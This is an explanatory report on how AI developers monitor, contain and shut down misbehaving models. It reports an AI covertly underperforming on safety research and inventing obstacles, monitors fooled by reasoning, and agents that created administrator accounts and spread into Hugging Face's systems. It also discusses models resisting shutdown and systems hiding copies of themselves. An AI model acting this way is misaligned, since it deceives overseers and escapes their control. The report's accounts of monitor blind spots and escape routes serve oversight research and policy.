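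Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI found this encouraging, since a model that cannot control its reasoning cannot easily disguise it. When the older GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it wrote that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

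That reassurance did not last long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The March figure is not directly comparable because it came from reasoning of a different length. A model's ability to control its reasoning does not prove that it hides anything. But in some tests, OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

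Some failures leave no clear trace in a model's reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers discovered the problem from the quality of the model's work, after noticing that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test, the model met about 10% of the marking criteria on tasks described as safety research and 16% on matching tasks described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, said there was no evidence that the model was being strategic, and that it might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

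Access to a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. AISI ran a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the difference. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not, so it is still worth monitoring. A developer could run one check on the actions alone and another that includes the reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alert. This would produce more false alarms, but it would prevent a persuasive explanation in the reasoning from overriding an alert based on the actions.

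### Privacy and confidentiality

Monitoring a model's use requires software, and sometimes people, to read what users thought was private, such as medical questions or unreleased code. If the developer in the earlier example sent every alert to a person, its staff would read about 1,000 innocent sessions a day. An automated second check would reduce this to about 50, protecting privacy and saving time.

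Some monitoring can be done on conversations with names removed. OpenAI, for example, uses de-identified conversations, subject to its privacy policies, to compare how different models respond in the same situation. But a developer can't block someone misusing a model without knowing which account they use, and a detailed conversation may identify its author even without a name. Keeping records for longer makes it easier to trace a slow attack, but it also exposes more data if the records are stolen. Hugging Face's logs of the July attack, for example, contained stolen credentials.

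A hospital that runs an open-weight model to protect patients' data would lose that protection if it had to share every session with the developer, so it makes more sense for the hospital to monitor the model itself. Monitoring poses much less risk to privacy when a developer is testing its own models, because the tests need not involve customers' conversations. Customers' privacy would therefore have been a poor reason to leave the ExploitGym tests unmonitored.

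Developers also want to protect their own secrets. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning. According to Exame, AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also prevented AISI from checking whether another company's model would have caught what OpenAI's missed.

AISI plans voluntary standards on monitoring. These would be especially useful if they led developers to publish comparable figures, such as how many known incidents their monitors miss, how long alerts take and how often people read innocent users' sessions. A developer with weak monitoring could still decline to follow the standards, which would also do little about models that people run privately.

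## How developers respond to an incident

An alert is useful only if someone who sees it can stop what is happening. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alert. Developers can shorten such delays by deciding in advance which staff may act and what actions they may take.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the idea of graduated responses in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They borrowed a process from cybersecurity in which a company prepares, monitors, acts, and then recovers and learns. "Deployment corrections" are restrictions on a model that people already use, from blocking one account to shutting the model down. The framework does not cover open-weight models.

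### The steps of a response

How fast a developer can respond depends mostly on its preparation. Staff work out what could go wrong, choose the signs that should trigger a response, and write down what to do about each. Executives have to give on-call staff the authority to stop a model, or those staff may lose time looking for a manager to approve it. The developer should also agree with its customers that it may restrict the service at short notice, and help them plan what to use instead.

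OpenAI now pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If safety, security and research staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, this rule would have required a pause about five hours earlier.

The rule might also have changed what happened after the alert of 27 June, when staff let the run continue. They already knew about the agents' message board, so they could not have called the alert false. The outcome would have depended largely on whether they classed the alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still working out which behaviour belongs at which severity level.

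The next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading before anyone has fixed the cause. On-call staff should be able to take narrow, reversible steps, such as pausing one agent, without approval. Steps that cut off many customers need approval from someone more senior, who must be reachable at night. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the intrusion. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

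Responders also need to save the evidence, and their leader needs the authority to stop other teams from erasing it during cleanup. OpenAI's repairs in early July, for example, erased the agents' message board. After the alert of 19 July, responders saved copies of the files that agents had stored in an outside account before removing them, and found the link to Hugging Face in those files.

The developer must warn anyone the model may have harmed, often before knowing the cause. Whoever leads the response should be free to decide to send the warning without waiting for lawyers to settle who is to blame. Formal reports to regulators can go through the lawyers, since the developer has days to file them.

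Engineers then repair the weakness, replace exposed passwords and remove anything the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

Someone who isn't waiting for the results should decide whether to restart. OpenAI restarted hastily in early July, and agents were back on the internet within hours. The company's new plan lists restart approval among the decisions that need a clear owner. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has considered each use of the affected models separately and restricted their network access.

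Finally, people who did not run the response should review it, with access to the records and the right to publish their findings. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, oversight by a board committee and a public report. It kept that promise within about five weeks and also let in outside investigators.

### Graduated measures

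Developers need a range of measures because incidents differ. Withdrawing a model to stop one criminal would cut off all its other users, when the developer could block the criminal's account instead. Blocking an account isn't enough when the model itself is faulty, because everyone else is still using it.

| Measure | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block or limit a user | One account is causing the harm | The person may open another account |
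| Limit how often people can use the model | The harm depends on volume, as in mass phishing | One serious act can still get through |
| Remove a tool | An agent is misusing web access or email | Honest tasks that need the tool stop working |
| Restrict a capability | The model gives dangerous help in one field | Filters also block legitimate researchers |
| Return to an older version | The trouble began with an update | The older version may have the same fault |
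| Withdraw the model | The harm is severe and nobody can isolate the cause | Every customer loses the service |

Developers can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests its customers may send each hour. The higher limit makes it practical to run agents for long periods, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding further restrictions. The exemption works only if the company drew up its list before the incident.

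O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers where harm spreads quickly and human judgement where a decision needs careful thought. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter of 2 September that it aims to build monitoring systems that can automatically shut down activity when they detect a sufficiently serious problem. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages do not answer.

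Internal tests are a sensible place to start using automatic shutdown, because after a false alarm developers would have to do little more than run the test again. Automatic shutdown is riskier for a service that hospitals use, because a false alarm could interrupt patients' care and an attacker might learn to trigger one on purpose.

### An agent in a hospital network

The July intrusion did limited immediate damage, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A hypothetical case shows how the response steps would work in such a setting.

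Suppose a software company sells 40 hospitals an agent that matches bills to patient records. The agent uses a model that runs on the model developer's servers. In six of the hospitals, the agent also passes urgent lab results to doctors.

**At 02:10 on Tuesday**, the developer's monitor flags the agent at one hospital. The agent has been trying to connect to machines unrelated to billing, and has logged in to one with a password it found in a shared folder. The monitor rates this severe and pages the engineer on call.

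**02:15.** The engineer has read the agent's recent actions but can't tell why it took them. A criminal may have taken over the software company's account, the agent may be looking for a missing file, or the hospital may have hired someone to test its security. She removes the agent's ability to connect to other machines, which would do little harm even if this were an authorised test. Then she rings the software company's emergency number.

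By **02:40**, nobody has answered. She cannot show that the alert is false, so she pauses the agent at that hospital, where it does only billing. She saves its instructions, actions and written reasoning, and notes the exact model version.

At 03:00, she reaches the hospital's night IT manager. The developer can stop the agent, but only the hospital knows what the affected machine is for and can disconnect it. The machine stores X-ray images. The manager changes the password and moves the doctors to a backup before disconnecting it.

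**04:30.** A search of other customers' records shows the same behaviour at two more hospitals. All three cases began after the developer updated the model on Monday, so a faulty update now looks like a much more likely cause than a criminal. The engineer wakes the incident manager, who has the authority to make changes for all customers and returns the 40 hospitals to the previous version. One of the two additional hospitals relies on the agent for laboratory results, so the agent keeps only that task there, without its network tools, until the morning staff can phone the results through.

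**09:00.** The developer's lawyers begin any reports the law requires, and the software company writes to all its customers. By the afternoon, engineers have found that the new version looks for another way in whenever a file is missing. They start correcting this and replay the three recorded cases to see whether it happens again.

The following week, a safety manager who does not work on the product lets the corrected version back into one hospital, with the hospital's agreement and under closer monitoring. The other 39 hospitals wait until it has run there for several days without trouble.

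### Acting too early and too late

If one in ten alerts like this is real, and a real intrusion does £500,000 of extra damage in half an hour, waiting that long costs £50,000 on average. Cutting one billing agent's network access for the same time might cost £1,000, so the engineer was right to cut it after five minutes rather than use her full 30 minutes. Withdrawing the model from every customer might cost £5 million, which is too much to justify on a single alert. By 04:30 she had three cases with a common cause, so a wider measure made sense.

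Withdrawing a model can cause harm as well as financial loss. If she had withdrawn the model at 02:15, six hospitals would have lost their channel for urgent results, with nobody ready to take over. Acting early can also deprive the developer of information, because a criminal who suddenly loses access knows that someone has noticed and may delete traces or move to accounts the developer has not found yet.

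If she had waited until the software company's office opened at nine, the agents would have had almost seven more hours in three hospitals. That is more than half the time OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

### What developers have published

Neilon (2024) found in *From Crisis to Control* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for handling incidents after a model's release. Anthropic, for example, had promised to develop incident procedures but gave no details.

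More policies have appeared since, but they mostly cover decisions made before release. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish safety policies and 12 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In an earlier edition, METR found that nine policies gave conditions for halting a planned release. A company that follows such a policy may still not know what to do when a released model misbehaves.

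The policies also tend to name committees. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Google DeepMind's framework, under which bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assessed models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. These arrangements suit decisions that can wait for a meeting, but they do not specify who may pause an agent in the middle of the night.

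Outside ratings differ a lot between companies. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed scores for whether companies had defined how staff should escalate an incident. Anthropic and xAI got 75%, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found no public plan from either Anthropic or OpenAI for controlling models used inside the company.

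In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards examined what Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published about containing a model that tries to escape human control. It found few protocols ready for an emergency, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Guidelight looked at six practices, including logging models' internal activity and pausing work when monitors flag more bad behaviour than usual. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

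Guidelight used only public documents, so a company with a low score may still have a plan. OpenAI's score rose partly because the company described how it had contained its models after the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that had never had such an accident, or had not disclosed one, would have had less to describe. Even OpenAI had no formal public plan for future incidents of this kind, though a spokesperson said the company had a process for restricting models or taking them offline and had used it.

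Anthropic's low score also contrasts with its first place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That index covers much more, including technical research and governance, so a company can do well overall without telling outsiders how it would stop a dangerous model. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as which behaviour triggers an alert, but those reasons do not apply to basic information such as who can order a pause or which number a hospital should ring.

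Developers also need to practise their plans. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs exercises in which teams play out possible incidents, according to Fakti.bg's summary of the article. Anthropic declined to comment. Executives across the industry have discussed scenarios such as agents going out of control during an internal test, or a cyberattack that cuts off water or electricity. Many people in the industry expected a serious incident within 6 to 12 months. A good exercise would test routine details, such as whether anyone answers the emergency number at night.

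### Pausing development

Sometimes the model's training is part of the problem, and restricting users does not fix that. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the intrusion, along with models derived from it. In August, it also slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for about two weeks. It used the time to improve its monitoring and add safety checks. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, questioned whether the public could rely on voluntary steps like this without stronger government oversight.

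Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The pause was a precaution, and he said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

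That is only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped. But the forecast measures how much time the pause gains, while Anthropic's stated aim was to make its work safer. To judge whether the pause achieved that, outsiders would need to know what the company fixed in those weeks and what would have made it wait longer.

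Withholding a model from release reduces risk less than it might seem to. In November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson replied, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). The July intrusion supports this, since an internal model did most of the damage.

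Shutting down a model is expensive, and the costs are much easier to see than the benefits. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a shutdown could break customers' applications and drive them to competitors. Customers who leave during a one-week pause may never come back, and nobody can point to an accident the pause prevented. Several frontier AI employees told Axios they feared their executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Anthropic has also been preparing to sell shares to the public, and public shareholders may be less patient with a pause than its current owners.

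A company that pauses alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in November for "common limits" across the industry, and said progress beyond them should depend on how well developers understand their models. Amodei had called for slower progress in September, but said this did not mean halting training. Shared limits would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of stopping, if each company could verify that the others were complying.

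Outside auditors could do some of that checking. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

The White House has since obtained a more definite promise in a voluntary accord signed in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). An internal team can act within minutes, but it works for the executives whose product it may have to stop. Auditors are more independent but much slower, so they are better suited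 to checking afterwards whether the team had the power to stop a model and used it.

The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Until then, auditors could at least compare the response times in a company's records with the limits it has set itself, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

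## What it takes to shut a model down

Shutting a model down means stopping every running copy that the person giving the order can reach. Those copies may be on machines that belong to several organisations, so a single "kill switch" may not stop them all. AI companies are already building emergency shutdown controls, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

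### Six actions that people call a kill switch

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 and wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may require restricting the agent's network access and cutting its link to the model, as well as stopping the agent's own program.

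If staff stop only the agent's software, its logins may stay open for another program to use. If they cut only the link to the model, the software gets no new instructions but may still finish the last one it received.

| Action | Who can take it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| End one task | The user, or the company that runs the agent | The agent's other tasks, and anything it has already asked other systems to do |
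| Cut off a user | The developer, or a cloud company that sells access | Everyone else's use, and any agents the user runs on a different model |
| Stop all inference | Whoever controls the servers that run the model | Programs that agents wrote or scheduled, and copies of the model on other servers |
| Isolate a network | The organisation that runs the network | Everything inside it, including a model hosted there |
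| Power down a data centre | Its operator | Copies in other data centres |
| Delete the weights | Whoever controls the storage | Backups, copies held by others, and any copy already loaded into a chip's memory |

Suppose a shop's AI agent restocks its warehouse. It has emailed orders to ten suppliers, set up a program that repeats the orders every midnight, and asked a haulage firm's agent to book lorries. The shop notices that the quantities are absurd and ends the task. The suppliers still fill the orders, the lorries still come, and at midnight the program orders again. Even stopping the model everywhere would not prevent the midnight orders, because the program that sends them doesn't use the model.

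The same problem can affect people who never dealt with the agent's owner. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed safety assessment in July found 19 instances across 10 test runs of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with an open-source software project. The attempt failed, but if people had installed the altered software, stopping the agent would not have removed it from their computers.

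The NCSC therefore wants each agent to have its own identity, and it includes every key and open session an agent holds when assessing the damage that agent could do. If the shop's agent has its own account, staff can cancel all of its access at once and search the records for everything it started. If it shares one with the accounts department, cutting off the agent would lock out their colleagues too.

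Where to cut an agent off also depends on how the organisation set it up. The NCSC's *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* describes four levels of network access, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). At the first level, an agent can reach the whole internet, so it may have left data or programs on outside services, as OpenAI's agents did in July. At the second, it can reach only an approved list of destinations. At the third, it can reach only the service that runs its model, and cutting that connection stops it from deciding anything further. At the fourth, the model runs inside the sandbox with the agent, which has no outside connection. This is the safest arrangement in normal use, but cutting the network won't stop the agent, so someone has to stop the program or switch off the machine.

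Cutting the power to a data centre stops every other customer's work in the building as well as the model. Batteries and generators may also keep the data centre running for some time after the grid supply stops. The model's weights remain on the disks, so it can start again when the power returns.

Of the six actions, only deleting the weights is meant to be permanent. It is rarely a good first step, because engineers may need to run the model again, in isolation, to find out why it misbehaved. A developer could instead keep one copy on storage with no network connection and delete the others.

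### Four places where a model may be running

A model on its developer's own servers is the easiest to stop. The developer can refuse new requests and then shut down each copy. But data-centre software often restarts programs that stop unexpectedly, so staff also have to change that software's instructions. They also need a complete list of the copies, including those in internal tests. OpenAI missed one version when it shut down its research models after the Hugging Face intrusion.

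Some developers let several cloud companies host a model. The developer can ask them to stop running it, but each company has to shut it down on its own machines. If each of five companies independently had a 95% chance of finishing within an hour, the chance that all five did would be only about 77%. Agreeing on a procedure in advance and practising it would improve those odds. The developer could also encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that no machine could load the model without the developer's permission. Withholding the key would prevent new copies from starting, but it would not stop copies that were already loaded.

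An open-weight model could remain available even if everyone who received a shutdown order obeyed it. The developer can take down its download page, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, which would stop many users, since a large model needs expensive chips that few people own. Anyone with suitable hardware could still run it, and someone could retrain or rename the model so that a cloud company would not easily recognise it.

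For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists limits on releasing the weights of high-risk models among the measures governments may need. Such limits work only if they are imposed before release, and they would also deny the model to legitimate users.

A stolen copy may at first be easier to stop than an open-weight model, because there may be only one. But withholding decryption keys won't stop it if the thief took the weights unencrypted. Police would have to find and seize the machines before the thief made more copies. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes as hard to recall as any open-weight one.

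Barnett and colleagues suggest designing models to run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked model file much less useful. They gave this idea their lowest grade for technological readiness, which is for technologies without working prototypes.

### Last-resort measures

A model that had copied itself to unknown machines would pose much the same problem as a stolen one. Barnett and colleagues think a system confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut one down after copies had spread across personal computers. Anyone trying would first have to find the hardware, for example by tracing the internet addresses the system used, and they warn this might be impossible.

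*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades the possible responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect no more than one data centre. The next restrict computing and networks more widely, and the most severe shut down power supplies and factories. A wider shutdown reaches more hidden copies but harms more people uninvolved in the incident. The most severe measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies.

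Gruetzemacher also recommends different methods for accidents and for systems that resist control. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt share trading in a crash. If two groups of agents are driving each other to trade ever faster, disconnecting them ends the problem. Against a system that resists, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

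Responders may not know at first which of the two kinds of incident they face. An automatic cut makes sense for both, as long as nobody resets it before finding the cause.

Turning everything back on could be the most dangerous moment. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When people relax the restrictions, the program reassembles the system. This is hypothetical, and a model spread so thinly might run very slowly, but it shows that stopping a system does not necessarily remove it. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely, which he thinks governments would be unlikely to do.

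In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and without other countries' help.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics. One explosion would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls cuts it to a tenth. The data centres might therefore survive while the power grid that hospitals depend on failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

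The second measure is to shut down the internet, which engineers built to keep working when parts of it fail. One way would be to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are headquartered in the United States. Many other computers store copies of the root servers' records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also avoid lookups by using the numerical addresses directly.

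Another way to shut down the internet would be to make the largest network companies stop telling each other how to route traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, which would have to control nearly all of them at once. People could also physically disconnect the buildings where networks meet, but there are more than 1,000 of these, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but the remaining traffic could take other routes. An internet shutdown of any kind would not delete any copies of the model, and people would have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

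The third measure is to use other AI systems. One type would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, while another would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, although they are highly speculative. The system searching for copies could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But a system with enough freedom to defeat the rogue one might be just as hard to control.

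If responders know which buildings house the system, cutting power to them does far less damage than any of these three measures. Otherwise, responders would have to accept enormous damage without being sure they had reached every copy. Vermeer concludes that the lack of good tools makes prevention and advance planning more important. His study is preliminary and covers only what one country might do at short notice, so countries that had planned together might have better options.

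### When a system has reason to accept being switched off

All of these measures are easier if the system does not resist. But a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has turned it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would instead have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

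The off-switch game has a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a move by chance that sets the action's true value before the game starts. Only the person knows this value.

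Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working, because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

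People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the robot carries out a good action with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*. Deferring is then worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.1 this is 5, which is still much better than acting at once. At *e* = 0.4 it falls to 2, which is no better than acting at once.

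The limit is 0.4 because the robot has a 0.4 chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99% sure the action was good would defer only to a person who was wrong less than 1% of the time. A more confident robot therefore has less reason to defer, even when its confidence is mistaken.

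An AI system is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes in its summary of the debate that too much uncertainty can also make a system perform badly.

The main objection is that the game assumes the robot has the right goal and is unsure only of the details. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a system whose programmers may have made a mistake. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its code makes the risky action look good in every case. A system with this error ignores an order to shut down because it calculates no benefit from obeying.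 In 5% of cases, the error coincides with the bad outcome, resulting in a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the system could ever gain, so people would do better not to use it.

Carey then supposes that the programmers make the system obey automatically once it receives an order. People can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts the risky one. This gives a result of 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid any situation in which someone could give the order, if it can, and the result is then again a loss of 50.

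Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a system without the error switches itself off and does nothing useful. If the reward only makes up for what the system loses by stopping, the system has no strong preference between stopping and continuing, so a tiny gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Soares and colleagues (2015) had found similar difficulties. They wanted a system that would obey the off switch, not block it or press it itself, and build other systems only if those obeyed it too. Carey found that the faulty system could fail each of these requirements, with or without the rewards for shutting down.

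*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends this objection by proving that no single reward score can guarantee all of the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every situation of a certain kind. The paper instead proposes giving the system several scores in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety goals. A developer would still have to train a model to adopt those goals, and training may not teach what the developer intended.

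These results describe idealised systems that calculate the best action, so they are not predictions of what a particular language model will do. In laboratory tests, however, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Carey suggests relying on one small part of the system that engineers can check thoroughly, instead of on all of the system's goals being correct. For today's models, this is a good reason to keep the off switch in separate software or hardware that the model cannot change.

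### Testing the switch and protecting it

A developer can describe a shutdown procedure without knowing whether it works. An independent test could start with the easy case, which does not require a dangerous model, by ordering a stop without warning the staff on duty. Testers would measure how long it takes for every copy to stop, look for copies missing from the developer's list, and check whether any scheduled programs or open logins remain.

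A shutdown test on a model that doesn't resist cannot show whether the switch would stop one that does. To find out, testers could play the part of the model and use the access its agents normally have to try to keep a harmless program running after the shutdown order. The OpenAI agents in July created administrator accounts for themselves, and they might have been able to disable a shutdown tool that relied on the same accounts. The testers should be independent of the developer, which has a commercial interest in a good result. Outside testers have already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and shutdown tools may well have gaps too.

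Attackers could also target a working shutdown switch. Someone who seized control of it could cut off every customer at once, including hospitals, or threaten to do so for ransom. An attacker misusing the model could block the switch to keep the model running. Vermeer raises a similar problem with the AI tools in his study. A built-in kill switch would let people turn them off after the crisis, but the rogue system might find and use it first.

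Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown makes the switch harder to seize. Suppose three managers each hold a key, each can be reached at night 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of having the key stolen in a given year. If one key is enough, someone can stop the model 99.9% of the time, but a thief has about a 3% chance of gaining that power during the year. If the switch needs two keys, managers can use it 97% of the time, and the thief's chance falls to about 0.03%. These figures assume that thefts are independent. If one computer stores all three keys, a single attack on it would defeat the scheme. The developer could keep the faster, single-key rule for small steps such as pausing one agent.

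Developers must also decide what happens if the switch breaks or someone tampers with it. Gruetzemacher argues that the model should then disconnect by default. Like automatic shutdown, this suits internal tests better than a model that hospitals use, because an attacker could cause an outage by damaging the switch. To reduce this danger, a developer could have the failure disconnect agents' tools first and give staff a few minutes to check before the whole service stops. However, a dangerous model would also keep running for those few minutes.

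## Who may order a shutdown

A developer may be able to shut down a model but have no duty to do so, and a government may have no legal power to order it. In June 2026, the US government had to use export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, because no American law specifically gives officials the power to halt a running AI system.

Someone with the authority to order a shutdown also has to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside him, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

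### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Institutions stopped most of the others. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies and courts ordered stops in 99 cases, and platforms or cloud providers stopped systems in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs stopped the other 32.

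Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone could have but did not. In the remaining 632, there was no usable way to stop them, and 506 of these lacked legal authority rather than technology. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict who would reoffend. They could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

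Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the cases separately. Their classifications of what had stopped the system matched in 80% of cases, but their classifications of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Perez resolved the differences using rules he had set in advance and his own judgement. He also checked 24 difficult cases where the models' classifications matched, and changed the classification in five.

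The finding about legal authority depends heavily on his rule that harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, automatically counts as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 had counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. That is an extreme assumption, because platforms can often remove a fake once they know about it.

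For systems that act with little supervision, the result reverses, and Perez found 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The database also omits most dangers that someone quietly stopped in time. Perez's study is reasonable evidence that nobody has clear authority over many ordinary AI systems, but weak evidence about frontier models.

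### Powers that governments already have

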